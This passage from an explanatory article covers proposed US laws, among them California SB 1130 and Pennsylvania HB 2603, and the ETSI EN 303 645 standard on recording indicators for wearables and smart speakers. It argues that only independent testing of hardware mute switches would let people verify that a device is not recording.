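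California came closest to passing such a law with Senate Bill 1130, which Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced in February 2026. A summary on the California State Senate website cited the risk of covert recording in places such as offices and medical facilities. Lawmakers amended the bill nine times, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1130* (2026), and both chambers passed it at the end of August. The governor then vetoed it, and the veto was still pending in the Senate on September 30.

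According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1130* (2026), the bill would have banned making or selling wearable recording devices in California from January 1, 2028, unless they had a light, sound or other indicator prominent enough to alert "a reasonable person in the vicinity". Each knowing violation would have carried a penalty of up to $2,500. The bill would also have banned disabling the indicator, selling products designed to disable it, and recording people without their explicit consent in parts of a business where they reasonably expect privacy. It exempted hearing aids and other devices that people use because of a disability.

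Prominence is a good test because it depends on whether people notice the signal. But the summary mentions no particular circuit or independent testing, so a bright software-controlled light would apparently have been enough.

The bill's effect would also have depended on what counts as capturing sound. Apple's Live Rewind keeps the last 15 seconds of sound in a buffer. The watch would have needed a signal for as long as the feature was on if buffering counted as capturing, but otherwise could have buffered speech without one. The bill also covered only wearables, so it would not have applied to a kitchen speaker.

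Lawmakers in other states have introduced similar or narrower proposals. BGR's *New Law Would Require A Recording Light On All Smart Glasses* describes Pennsylvania's House Bill 2603, which Representative Joe Ciresi introduced on June 5, 2026. The bill, which the headline wrongly calls a law, would require a light on new wearable recorders and make it illegal to disable that light. LexisNexis' *Privacy concerns about smart glasses catch legislators' eyes* reports that Louisiana lawmakers also introduced legislation on wearables that year.

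A European security standard for connected consumer products, ETSI EN 303 645, has a more modest rule that does cover smart speakers. Makers that follow the standard have to document every external sensor, including microphones, in a way that users can find and understand. Had Google followed it, the company would have had to list the microphone in its alarm keypad. Buyers can learn from this documentation that a device has a microphone, but not whether the microphone is on.

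### A promise specific enough to break

None of these laws, guidelines and bills gives people a way to verify that a device is not recording. They require makers to be truthful about a microphone, to have a legal basis for what it picks up or, in the vetoed bill, to signal when it is capturing sound. A person in the room still has to trust the maker, or wait for a regulator or a court to find out whether the device was recording.

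The law gives specific promises more weight than vague ones. Amazon says that its button disconnects power to the microphones, which is a specific claim about a circuit, and it has no FAQ saying that the circuit sometimes fails. If the claim were false, Amazon couldn't defend itself as it did over false wakes. "We take your privacy seriously" is so vague that it can hardly be false. A buyer who wants legal protection is therefore better off choosing a maker that says exactly what its switch disconnects, although after *Garner* a buyer suing privately in Washington would also need evidence of having read the claim.

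Somebody would still have to discover that the claim was false. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over evidence, and *Garner* made Amazon's error rates public, but that took nearly five years and didn't show any owners whether their own speaker was recording. A law aimed at verification would have to require a mute that software can't undo, have an independent laboratory trace the circuit in units bought from ordinary shops, and require a new test whenever the maker changed the board. Regulators already require tests of this kind for some products that buyers can't test themselves, such as child car seats.
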